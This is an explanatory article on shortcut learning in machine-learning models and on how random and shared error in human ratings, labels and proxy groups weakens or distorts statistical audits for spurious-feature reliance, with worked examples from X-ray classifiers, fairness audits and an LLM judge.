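# Noise in human judgments and the power to detect shortcut learning in models

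## What a shortcut is, and how people's judgments are used to look for one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets the right answers for a reason unrelated to the task. The model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as an image, with the right answer, called its label. Training favours whatever pattern in the inputs best predicts the labels, so if an irrelevant pattern predicts them best, the model may well learn it. It then scores well on its training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data where the pattern no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions, such as real use.

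A classifier can be trained to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age bands, which a radiologist would judge from the bones. If every film of a child who has not reached puberty carries one hospital's tag, and no other film does, the tag predicts the pre-puberty label perfectly, and a network may learn it more easily than fine differences in bone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created this situation by pasting the tag "MGH" onto the pre-puberty films in a collection of hand radiographs and training networks on the result. To check that a network used the tag, they added it to untagged films that the network had not placed in the pre-puberty band and measured how often the answer switched to pre-puberty. They classed a network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time,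 and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for the tag and for the other artefacts they tried.

The tag is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The state of the bones is a genuine feature because it bears on the task. The shortcut is the rule that a tag means pre-puberty. It is a planted shortcut because the researchers added the tag, so they know the truth about the model before any audit begins.

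Shortcuts like this can also arise without anyone planting them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the gap nearly disappeared.

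A tag can correlate with age in the data whether or not a model uses that correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Being able to read the hospital off a model's internal representation doesn't show that the model relies on it, as a pathology example in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) illustrates. Zhang removed most of the hospital information from a model's features, and the AUC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis hardly depended on the hospital information.

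### Why the data alone cannot settle which feature is spurious

Both the bones and the tag predict the label, and nothing in the training data marks either as the right one to use. A test on held-out films from the same source does not help, because a classifier that uses either one will pass.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turned this into a proof. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, which one can picture as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. The data look like this:

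| Which features match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes can produce exactly this table. In the first, shape determines the label with 25% noise, and colour is a spurious feature that follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label with 15% noise, and shape is the spurious feature that follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. In both cases, shape matches the label 75% of the time overall and colour 85%, and the four shares are the same (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 for the top row, and so on).

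Lin and colleagues prove that data of this kind always have such a twin. An algorithm that seems to find the genuine feature unaided therefore relies on an assumption about what genuine features tend to be like. They tested one such method on new data in which the spurious link was reversed. Its accuracy was 67% when shape was the genuine feature and 18% when colour was.

It helps if the learner also knows which half each example came from, because the spurious feature is the one whose link to the label shifts between the halves. But someone has to decide that hospital, and not scanner or year, is the right way to split the films, and the tag's link to the label has to differ across that split. If ten hospitals all tag their youngest patients, for example, splitting by hospital doesn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that without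 such variation, the genuine features can stay unidentifiable even with unlimited data.

A more basic difficulty is that whether a feature is "spurious" depends on what one wants the model to do. If the task were to sort X-rays by hospital, the tag would be the genuine feature and the bones would be a distraction. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how 287 papers used the word and found that very few gave it a formal causal definition. About 44% judged a correlation by whether it holds up on new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, 28% by whether it does harm and 18% by whether a human would use it, with some papers in more than one group.

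A feature can meet one of these criteria and not another. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so it shows up on X-rays of patients already diagnosed with one. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier that looks for the drain might work at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department. The definition of a spurious feature above is based on relevance to the task, so applying it takes someone who knows the task.

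*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) argues that whoever judges whether a feature is spurious must be a person, because models learn from statistics alone and have little knowledge of the world beyond their dataset. That argument is less convincing now. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) instead uses an AI model, which looks at a highlighted part of a chest X-ray and scores it from 0 (clearly evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). But the model's instructions list what should count as spurious, including drains, wires, pacemakers and image borders, so much of the human knowledge is now in the prompt. The proof by Lin and colleagues rules out deciding from the data alone, so the judgment requires outside knowledge, which still comes mostly from people.

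### Where people come in

A human signal is any measurement an auditor takes from people and uses to judge a model. For the hand X-rays, it could be any of the following.

- Labels. A radiologist assigns each film an age band, or notes whether it carries a tag. An audit may need both, and both can be wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, inspected five chest X-rays and found that three listed as having no drain did have one. A network trained on non-experts' annotations had produced those labels. Five films are too few to give an error rate.
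- Preference comparisons. A rater sees two outputs, for instance two written reports on the same film, and picks the better one. Developers of language models rely heavily on choices of this sort.
- Marked regions. A rater outlines the part of the film that bears on the answer.
- Gaze. An eye tracker records where a person looks. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, treat such recordings as the ground truth for where a model ought to attend, on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. A radiologist may of course glance at a tag without using it.
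- Judgments that a feature is genuine or spurious. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, collected these for 1,160 features inside an image model. For each one, five crowd workers saw the images that activated it most, with the relevant area highlighted, and decided whether it belonged to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. The majority vote made 160 of them spurious.
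- Verdicts on explanations. A person studies some account of how the model reached its answers and decides whether the model is fit for use. Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment.

### Reading a saliency map

The explanation of a model's output that people see most often is a saliency map, a picture that scores how much each part of the input contributed to that output. Stefani and colleagues formally define a saliency method as one that takes a model, an image and a class, and returns a signed score for every location in the image. One way to compute the scores is to cover a patch of the image with something neutral, run the model again and record how far its score for the class drops. Another is to calculate how steeply the class score changes with each pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network.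 Software then turns the location scores into colours, often with red for the highest, and lays them over the image.

The reader looks for the brightest area and asks what is there. Red over the bones of the hand suggests that the classifier uses bone, and red over the tag suggests that it uses the tag. But a red area can cover more than one object. In a map shown by Singla and Feizi, it covers both a cougar and some wires, and they needed a second technique, which exaggerates the feature in the image, to establish that the classifier was using the wires rather than the cougar. Some features, such as the sex of a person in a photograph, have no particular location for a map to highlight.

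A bright spot may also mark something that the model detects but does not use. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, mapped where individual components of a vision network attend on chest X-rays. On one film, a single component put 34.6% of its attention on one of 196 patches, a corner with text stamped on it, and the map was nearly black everywhere else. Yet when they disabled that component in two diagnostic classifiers, predictions for films that triggered this behaviour changed no more than predictions for other films. They attributed this to other components carrying the same information, but the result would look much the same if the classifiers did not use the text.

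A saliency map also describes only one output of one model. Zech and colleagues published a heatmap that highlights a metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray. The heatmap came from a network they had trained to identify the hospital, but Bell and Wang describe it as coming from the pneumonia classifier. Experiments on how often readers of saliency maps reach the right verdict have had discouraging results.

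### The audit as a hypothesis test

An audit is a procedure that ends in a verdict on whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Whatever human signal goes into it, one can treat it as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model does not rely on the feature, and the auditor gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A false positive is a report of reliance where there is none. A false negative is a failure to report reliance that exists. For a hospital that is thinking of buying the hand classifier, the outcomes are these:

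| | The classifier ignores the tag | The classifier relies on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports reliance | False positive: the hospital turns down a sound classifier, or pays to retrain it | Correct detection: the hospital learns of the fault before any patient is affected |
| Audit reports no reliance | Correct clearance: the hospital deploys a sound classifier | False negative: the hospital deploys a classifier that misjudges children's ages once the tags change |

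Power is the probability that a test detects a model's reliance on a shortcut when that reliance exists. An audit's power depends on how strong the reliance is. It is easier to detect in a classifier that changes its answer on 90% of tagged films than in one that changes it on 15%. Using more films and more raters also generally raises the power.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how an audit performs over many models. Sensitivity is the share of models with a shortcut that the audit flags, and specificity is the share of models without one that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a hospital network audits 100 classifiers, 20 of which rely on a tag, and the audit has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 12 of the 20 that rely on the tag and 8 of the 80 that don't. So 8 of the 20 flagged classifiers are sound, and 8 of the 80 unflagged classifiers have the shortcut. The same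 two measures can describe a single rater who sorts features into genuine and spurious.

Because the null hypothesis is that the model does not rely on the shortcut, the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects that it does. An audit too weak to find anything will pass nearly every classifier, and readers can't tell from the result "no evidence of reliance on the tag" whether the test had a power of 95% or 15%.

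### Random error and shared error

People's judgments contain error, and reliability is the usual measure of how much. It is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variance in a measurement that comes from real differences between items rather than from error. Suppose raters score 200 hand X-rays for how mature the bones look. The scores differ partly because the hands differ and partly because the raters are tired, hurried or unsure. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in the scores comes from differences between the hands. Reliability depends on the X-rays as well as the raters. It would drop if all the children were ten years old, because their bones would differ less in maturity.

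Random error has no pattern across raters. One rater may score a film too high and another too low, so the average of many scores comes close to the truth. Random error shrinks the associations that an audit measures, an effect called attenuation, and this reduces the audit's statistical power. An auditor who can afford more raters can reduce the error by averaging their scores.

Shared error is error that several raters make in the same direction on the same item. Five crowd workers who do not know which bones matter for judging age may all mark the wrong ones, and a sixth would probably do the same, so averaging their marks does not remove the error. Because the workers agree with one another, an estimate of reliability based on their agreement will also be too high. Raters can even share the error that the shortcut produces. If the people who labelled the hand films noticed the tag and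 let it influence their estimates of age, their labels will favour a classifier that does the same, and comparing the classifier with those labels will not reveal the shortcut.

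## How random error in a human signal weakens a measured association

Suppose an auditor suspects that the hand classifier leans further towards "pre-puberty" when the hospital tag is more conspicuous. Raters score how conspicuous the tag is on each film, and the auditor fits a straight line that predicts the classifier's pre-puberty score from their ratings. A steeper line suggests that the classifier relies more on the tag. Random error in the ratings makes the line too flat on average.

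In the simplest version of this problem, which statisticians call classical measurement error, each rating equals the true value plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. The error must also be non-differential, meaning it carries no information about the classifier's score beyond what the true value carries. Raters who could see the classifier's answers while scoring the tags might break that condition.

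### The attenuation factor

Write X for the true conspicuousness of a tag, e for the rater's error and Y for the classifier's score. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor, so perfect ratings would give

true slope = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

The auditor only has X + e. The National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, works out what happens next. The numerator stays the same, because e is unrelated to Y. The denominator grows, because the variances of unrelated quantities add up:

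measured slope = cov(X, Y) / (var(X) + var(e)) = true slope × var(X) / (var(X) + var(e))

The last fraction is the attenuation factor, and it equals the reliability of the ratings. If the true values have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.8, and a true slope of 0.50 is measured as 0.40. According to Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, the slope loses 1% when the standard deviation of the errors is a tenth of that of the true values, 10% when it is a third, and 50% when the two are equal.

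The films with the highest ratings illustrate why random error weakens the association. Some have very conspicuous tags, and others have ordinary tags that a rater scored too high. On average, their tags are less conspicuous than the ratings suggest, so the classifier reacts to them less than one would expect from the ratings. The reverse happens among the films with the lowest ratings.

Collecting more films does not remove this bias, because the formula does not depend on sample size. A more flexible statistical model does not help either. Ting trained a small neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy examples of the rule y = 2x. Its predictions shrank by the same factor as those of an ordinary regression line, to about half the proper range when the error was as large as the signal. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, made no difference.

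Random error in the outcome, unlike error in the predictor, leaves the slope right on average. Suppose software measures the size of each tag exactly, and the raters instead score how far the classifier's age band is from what they see in the bones. Their error is now in Y, so the variance of X contains no error, and because the error is unrelated to X, the covariance does not change. At any given tag size, the ratings that are too high cancel those that are too low. But the points lie further from the line, so the auditor is less certain of the slope.

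A correlation shrinks in both cases. To get it, one divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables, and error in either variable inflates its standard deviation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to a measured 0.21 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the other variable contains no error. If the other variable has a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation is 0.19.

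### What the loss costs in films

A standard approximation gives the number of items an auditor needs to detect a correlation r with 80% power at the 5% level:

n = 3 + ((1.960 + 0.842) / arctanh r)²

The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The arctanh, or inverse hyperbolic tangent, rescales correlations so that their sampling error is about the same whether they are weak or strong. For r = 0.30, the arctanh is 0.3095 and n is 85 films. The table repeats the calculation for noisier ratings and shows the power of the test if the auditor still uses 85 films.

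| Reliability of the ratings | Expected correlation | Films for 80% power | Power with 85 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 85 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 173 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.150 | 347 | 28% |

Halving the reliability of the ratings roughly doubles the number of films needed to detect an association. This matches a National Cancer Institute rule of thumb that the effective sample size is the actual sample size times the reliability. An auditor with 173 films whose ratings have a reliability of 0.5 has about as much information as one with 85 perfectly rated films.

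Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn epidemiologists that low reliability can require samples 50 or more times as large. By the same rule of thumb, a fiftyfold increase corresponds to a reliability of 0.02 in one variable, or about 0.14 in each of two. They also point out that the extra data restore only precision. With a reliability of 0.5, the slope estimated from a million films would be very precise but still half the true slope.

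The bias matters less in an audit that only tests whether the classifier uses the tag at all. If the classifier ignores the tag, the true slope is zero, and multiplying it by any attenuation factor still gives zero. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* makes this point about diet and disease. With a single noisy predictor, the false positive rate stays at its nominal level and only the power falls. This is no longer guaranteed when the analysis also includes a noisy control variable.

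Attenuation is an average effect over many audits, and any single audit can overestimate a correlation. With 85 films, an observed correlation must exceed about 0.213 to be significant. At a reliability of 0.5 the expected correlation is 0.212, so every significant result will be larger than expected. As van Smeden and colleagues note, selecting significant results from noisy, imprecise data can lead to substantial overestimates. An auditor who tests fifty candidate features and reports the three that reach significance should expect some of them to look stronger than they are.

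### Yes/no judgments

Many human signals are yes-or-no judgments rather than scores. Suppose the auditor knows which films carry the tag, and a rater decides for each film whether the classifier's age band is wrong. The auditor compares how often the rater calls the age band wrong for tagged and untagged films.

Let p be the true share of wrong answers in one of the groups. The rater flags wrong answers at a rate equal to the sensitivity, and mistakenly flags right answers at a rate of one minus the specificity. So the share of flagged films is

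p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term on the right is the same in both groups, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's. This leaves the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, true error rates of 40% and 20% become measured rates of 38% and 24%, and the difference falls from 20 points to 14. To detect it with 80% power, the auditor would need about 168 films in each group instead of 79. The multiplier is zero for a rater who tosses a coin or flags everything.

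Random error in a yes/no outcome shrinks the measured difference between two groups, while random error in a numerical outcome leaves a slope unchanged. This is because a yes/no error necessarily depends on the true answer. A rater can only get a true "yes" wrong by answering "no", and a true "no" wrong by answering "yes", so the errors always bring the two groups' measured rates of "yes" closer together.

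The calculation assumes that the rater is equally accurate on tagged and untagged films. Suppose instead that the classifier ignores the tag and is wrong on 20% of films in both groups, but seeing a tag makes the rater suspicious and lowers specificity from 0.9 to 0.8 on tagged films. The rater then flags 32% of tagged films and 24% of untagged ones, so the audit shows a gap of eight percentage points even though the classifier has no shortcut.

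Random label errors can also make a sound model look bad on measures other than a difference between groups, such as calibration. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random, those predictions will appear to be right only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, measured this effect by flipping up to 30% of the test labels in several datasets without changing the models. On an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the change was larger for the smallest demographic group than for the largest. However, they flipped labels uniformly at random, and real annotators' mistakes may follow a pattern.

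### Errors in the group label

The error can also be in the grouping. Suppose nobody recorded which films carry a tag, so a rater sorts them into "tagged" and "untagged" piles, and the auditor compares how often the classifier answers "pre-puberty" in each. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of films in the "tagged" pile that really are tagged, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share in the "untagged" pile that really are untagged.

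Each pile contains some films that belong in the other, so its average is a mixture of the two true averages. If the classifier answers "pre-puberty" on a share a of truly tagged films and a share b of truly untagged ones, the "tagged" pile has an average of PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × b. The "untagged" pile has an average of NPV × b + (1 − NPV) × a. Subtracting gives

measured difference = (a − b) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

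Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) depend heavily on how common the tag is. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 films and is correct on 90% of the tagged films and 90% of the untagged ones. If 500 films carry the tag, both predictive values are 0.9 and the measured difference is 80% of the true one. If only 100 carry it, the rater labels 90 tagged films and 90 untagged ones as tagged, so the PPV is 0.5. The NPV is 0.988, and the measured difference is only 49% of the true one. A rare spurious feature is therefore much harder to audit with imperfect labels than a common one.

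### What audits with guessed groups have found

The best evidence on this kind of error comes from fairness audits, where analysts often have to guess people's race because laws or privacy rules prevent them from recording it. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that, with two groups and a yes/no classifier, the error in the measured gap is at most the true gap times the sum of the shares of people wrongly placed in each group, (1 − PPV) + (1 − NPV). This upper limit equals the loss in the formula above. Because the loss is proportional to the true gap, the audit understates the gap by the largest amount when the model is most biased.

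They illustrate the danger with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. When they guessed race from last names, some models showed a disparity of 0.02 when the true disparity was above 0.10. The guesses also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, although the trees were fairer. Simple shrinkage cannot explain that reversal. The predictive values depend on the people and the guesses, not on the model, so they would shrink both models' gaps in prediction rates by the same factor and keep them in the same order. Either the guessing errors were related to the models' predictions, which breaks an assumption of the formula, or chance contributed.

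Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separate the two effects. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race and matched each one to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and location. American regulators and insurers use similar methods. The guesses were right for 81% of voters.

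To isolate the effect of mixing, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported group and compared the guessed groups. Finally, they compared the guessed groups on the actual premiums. The table gives each group's extra monthly premium relative to White voters, in dollars.

| Group | Self-reported race | Guessed race, mixing alone | Guessed race, actual premiums |
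|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone removes about a third of the gap between Black and White voters. The formula for two groups gives a similar result. Leaving other groups aside, 77.4% of the voters guessed to be Black were Black and 88.9% of those guessed to be White were White, which gives a factor of 0.66 and a gap of $1.76. Voters of other groups account for the remaining few cents. White voters make up two thirds of the sample and have the lowest premiums, so even with 81% accuracy, those wrongly guessed to be minorities reduce every gap.

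With more than two groups, error does not necessarily shrink every difference between them. Xin and colleagues prove that the overall spread between groups shrinks if, for each pair of groups, as many people are misclassified in one direction as in the other. They describe the errors between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but they count 140,072 Black voters misclassified as White and 82,036 White voters misclassified as Black, so the condition holds only loosely.

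The last column of the table is more worrying for an auditor, because the gap for Black voters is overstated. The method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their neighbourhood, so a White voter in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be counted as Black, and also has that ZIP code's higher premium. After adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 with guessed race, against $1.74 with self-reported race. The design probably makes this error more likely, since location affects both the guesses and the premiums. But an audit of X-rays could easily have the same flaw. If raters guess a film's hospital from its contrast or framing, they use the same pixels as the classifier, and their mistakes may well correlate with its answers.

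An auditor may also know the groups but have to guess which items to compare. For example, the auditor might want to compare tagged and untagged films only among children whose bones look immature, and ask a rater to pick out those films. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation. Suppose that, in both groups, at least 90% of the films the rater picks qualify, and the rater picks at least 90% of the films that qualify. Each group's rate can then be off by up to 0.10, and the gap between the two rates by up to 0.20. A measured gap of 0.15 could therefore come from a true gap anywhere between −0.05 and 0.35.

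That limit covers the worst case, and their simulations reach it only when the data are unrestricted. They derive tighter limits for cases where the model's answers do not differ too much between correctly and incorrectly picked items. The error then depends mainly on how well the rater picks, because the effect of the remaining correlations is quadratic and shrinks quickly as they do. An auditor can measure the rater's accuracy on a checked subset, but would need checked films from both groups to know whether the tighter limits apply.

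### Spearman's correction

If the reliabilities are known, one can reverse the attenuation of a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the method in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing (2026)* corrects for random error in human ratings when evaluating a model that estimates how safe a street looks in a photograph. The model's scores correlated at 0.262 with people's average ratings. Each average came from about seven ratings and had a reliability of about 0.54, whose square root is 0.737. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives 0.355, an estimate of what the correlation would be if the averages had no random error.

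The corrected correlation estimates how strong the association is, but the correction doesn't help show whether there is one, because it stretches the confidence interval along with the estimate. For example, suppose an audit of 85 films with a reliability of 0.5 finds a correlation of 0.212, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.41. The correction raises the estimate to 0.30 and the upper end of the interval to 0.58, but the lower end stays just below zero, so the result is still not significant.

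In practice the auditor has to estimate the reliabilities too, which adds uncertainty. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models (2026)* identifies this as a drawback of the correction when reliabilities are low. The figures in *Right Order, Wrong Scale (2026)*, an audit of language models that rate how AI bears on occupations, show how large the uncertainty can be. Splitting the human raters at random and comparing the two halves gave their occupation averages a reliability of 0.093, so even an error-free score could correlate with those averages at only about 0.30. Correcting for that would multiply a correlation by 3.3, but given the wide interval reported for the agreement between halves, the multiplier could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.

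When an estimated reliability is close to zero, the corrected value becomes very large. In *Measured or Real*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores of how hard a training image is for a network to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes, using two training runs in place of two raters. In 70 of the classes, Spearman's formula gave an impossible correlation, greater than 1 in size, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the corrected value has infinite expected squared error among cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive, even if the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs.

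Cutting corrected correlations above 1 back to 1 is not a good remedy. Li and Ni simulated 50 items measured three times each, with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2. The mean squared error was 0.12 without any correction and 0.52 when corrected values were cut back to the possible range. A valid confidence interval at that reliability was about 1.9 wide on average, nearly the full range of a correlation, which is 2.

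One recommended rule is to correct the measured association only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to use the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the divisor, so that the correction is more likely to be too small than too large. With 50 items or fewer and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the association uncorrected in 84% to 94% of simulations. With 500 items, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The correction is therefore least dependable in small audits with noisy raters, where attenuation is worst.

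The correction also assumes that the errors in the two variables are unrelated. If the same rater scores both the tag and the classifier's answer on a film, a bad day could push both scores in the same direction and inflate the measured correlation, which the correction would then inflate further. In Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors added 0.15 to the estimate.

### Berkson error

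Some errors do not flatten the slope at all. Suppose rating every film costs too much, so the auditor works out how conspicuous the tags are at each hospital on average and gives every film its hospital's value. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes the same practice in studies of pollution and workplace hazards, where researchers assign people the average exposure of their group. The true values now vary around the assigned value, whereas in classical error the ratings vary around the true value. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and write it as

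true value = assigned value + error

with an error unrelated to the assigned value. Among films with an assigned value of 6, some tags are really a 5 and others a 7, but they average 6. The classifier's average score for those films is therefore the right one for a 6, and the line through the hospital averages has the correct slope. If the auditor took the error for classical and divided the slope by the reliability, the result would be too steep.

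The power still falls because the assigned values ignore differences between films from the same hospital. The predictor therefore varies less, and the classifier's responses to those differences add scatter around the line. The National Cancer Institute gives the same rule of thumb as before, that the effective sample size is multiplied by the squared correlation between the assigned and true values. If half the variance in conspicuousness lies between hospitals and half within them, a true correlation of 0.30 drops to 0.21, and the auditor needs about 173 films instead of 85. The slope stays correct only if the hospital averages are accurate. If the auditor bases each average on two or three hurried ratings, the averages also contain classical error, and the slope flattens again.

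## How an imperfect measure of the genuine feature makes the spurious one look used

Random error in a single predictor reduces an audit's power without adding false positives, but error in a control variable can add them. Suppose a company uses a language model as a judge to score written answers, and an auditor suspects that the judge rewards length. Long answers do get higher scores, but they may also be better on average, and then a judge that responds only to quality would score them higher too.

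To separate the two explanations, the auditor has people rate each answer's quality (the genuine feature), counts its words with software (the spurious feature), and fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from the rating and the word count. The coefficient of word count is the difference in score between answers with the same rating that differ by one unit in length. If it is clearly above zero, the auditor concludes that the judge relies on length. But the regression holds the rating fixed, and answers with the same rating can differ in quality.

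### Where the false coefficient comes from

Two answers, one 600 words long and the other 200, might both get a human rating of 7 out of 10. If long answers tend to be better, the long one is probably a little better than a 7 and the short one a little worse. A judge that responds accurately to quality will therefore score the long one higher, and a regression of the judge's scores on human rating and length will show an effect of length even though the judge ignores length. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

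To see how large the effect is, let the judge's score equal the true quality, G. Scale G and the word count, S, so that each has a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. The rating is G plus classical error and has a reliability of L, so its variance is 1/L. Least squares sets the two coefficients so that the predicted score has the same covariance with each predictor as the actual score:

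with word count: r = b(words) + r × b(rating)

with the rating: 1 = r × b(words) + b(rating) / L

The first equation gives b(words) = r × (1 − b(rating)). Substituting this into the second and solving gives

b(rating) = L(1 − r²) / (1 − Lr²)

b(words) = r(1 − L) / (1 − Lr²)

The coefficient of word count is correctly zero if the rating is perfect, and r if the rating is worthless, the same as with no control. The table shows results for ratings between these extremes when r is 0.7. For the last two columns, the judge's scores also include random variation with a variance of 1, which doesn't change either coefficient on average.

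| Reliability of the rating | Coefficient of word count (truth: 0) | Coefficient of the rating (truth: 1) | False positives with 100 answers | False positives with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 14% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 37% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 81% | over 99% |

At a reliability of 0.6, length seems to matter almost as much as quality to a judge that ignores it.

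*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the bias is the product of three quantities: the strength of the genuine feature's effect on the output, the error variance of the rating, and a term that grows as the rating and the spurious feature become more closely related. Audits are therefore most prone to this bias when the model relies heavily on the genuine feature, as it should, and the spurious feature closely tracks the genuine one in the data. A model is also most likely to learn a shortcut from such data.

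The bias can also hide a shortcut. If the judge penalised length, with a true coefficient of −0.40, the false +0.40 would cancel it and the judge would look neutral. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* makes the same point about medicine, where error in measuring confounders can push an estimate away from zero or towards it. Any extra significant results this error produces come from bias, not from a gain in power.

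### Why a larger sample makes the false positive more certain

As with attenuation, more data do not remove the bias. With a reliability of 0.6, a larger sample only estimates the biased coefficient, 0.40, more precisely. The significance test correctly shows that this coefficient is not zero, but the auditor is wrong to read it as the judge's reliance on length. With more reliable ratings, it just takes a larger sample to produce the same rate of false positives. In the table, a reliability of 0.9 with 1,000 answers gives as many false positives as 0.6 with 100.

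Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how common this could be in social science. They use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days of data in which people rated the heat with a reliability of 0.40. That is about right for a single question, since a scale of six such questions would have a reliability of 0.8. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. It fell to only 0.33 after controlling for the ratings, but to −0.02 after controlling for the actual temperature. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the analysis that controlled for the ratings found a link between sales and deaths 92% of the time.

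They also calculated false positive rates for combinations of sample size and correlation typical of different fields. In the table below, the control has the listed correlation with both the suspected feature and the outcome, and the suspected feature has no effect of its own.

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.8 | False positives, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
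| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The rates mostly rise down the table even though the correlations weaken. An automated audit can easily cover 30,000 answers, so it belongs near the bottom of the table.

Reporting an estimate instead of a significance test does not help. In one example, the true partial correlation (the correlation that remains after controlling for the other feature) was 0.01. With reliabilities of 0.4 and a sample of 100, the average estimate was 0.22, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value.

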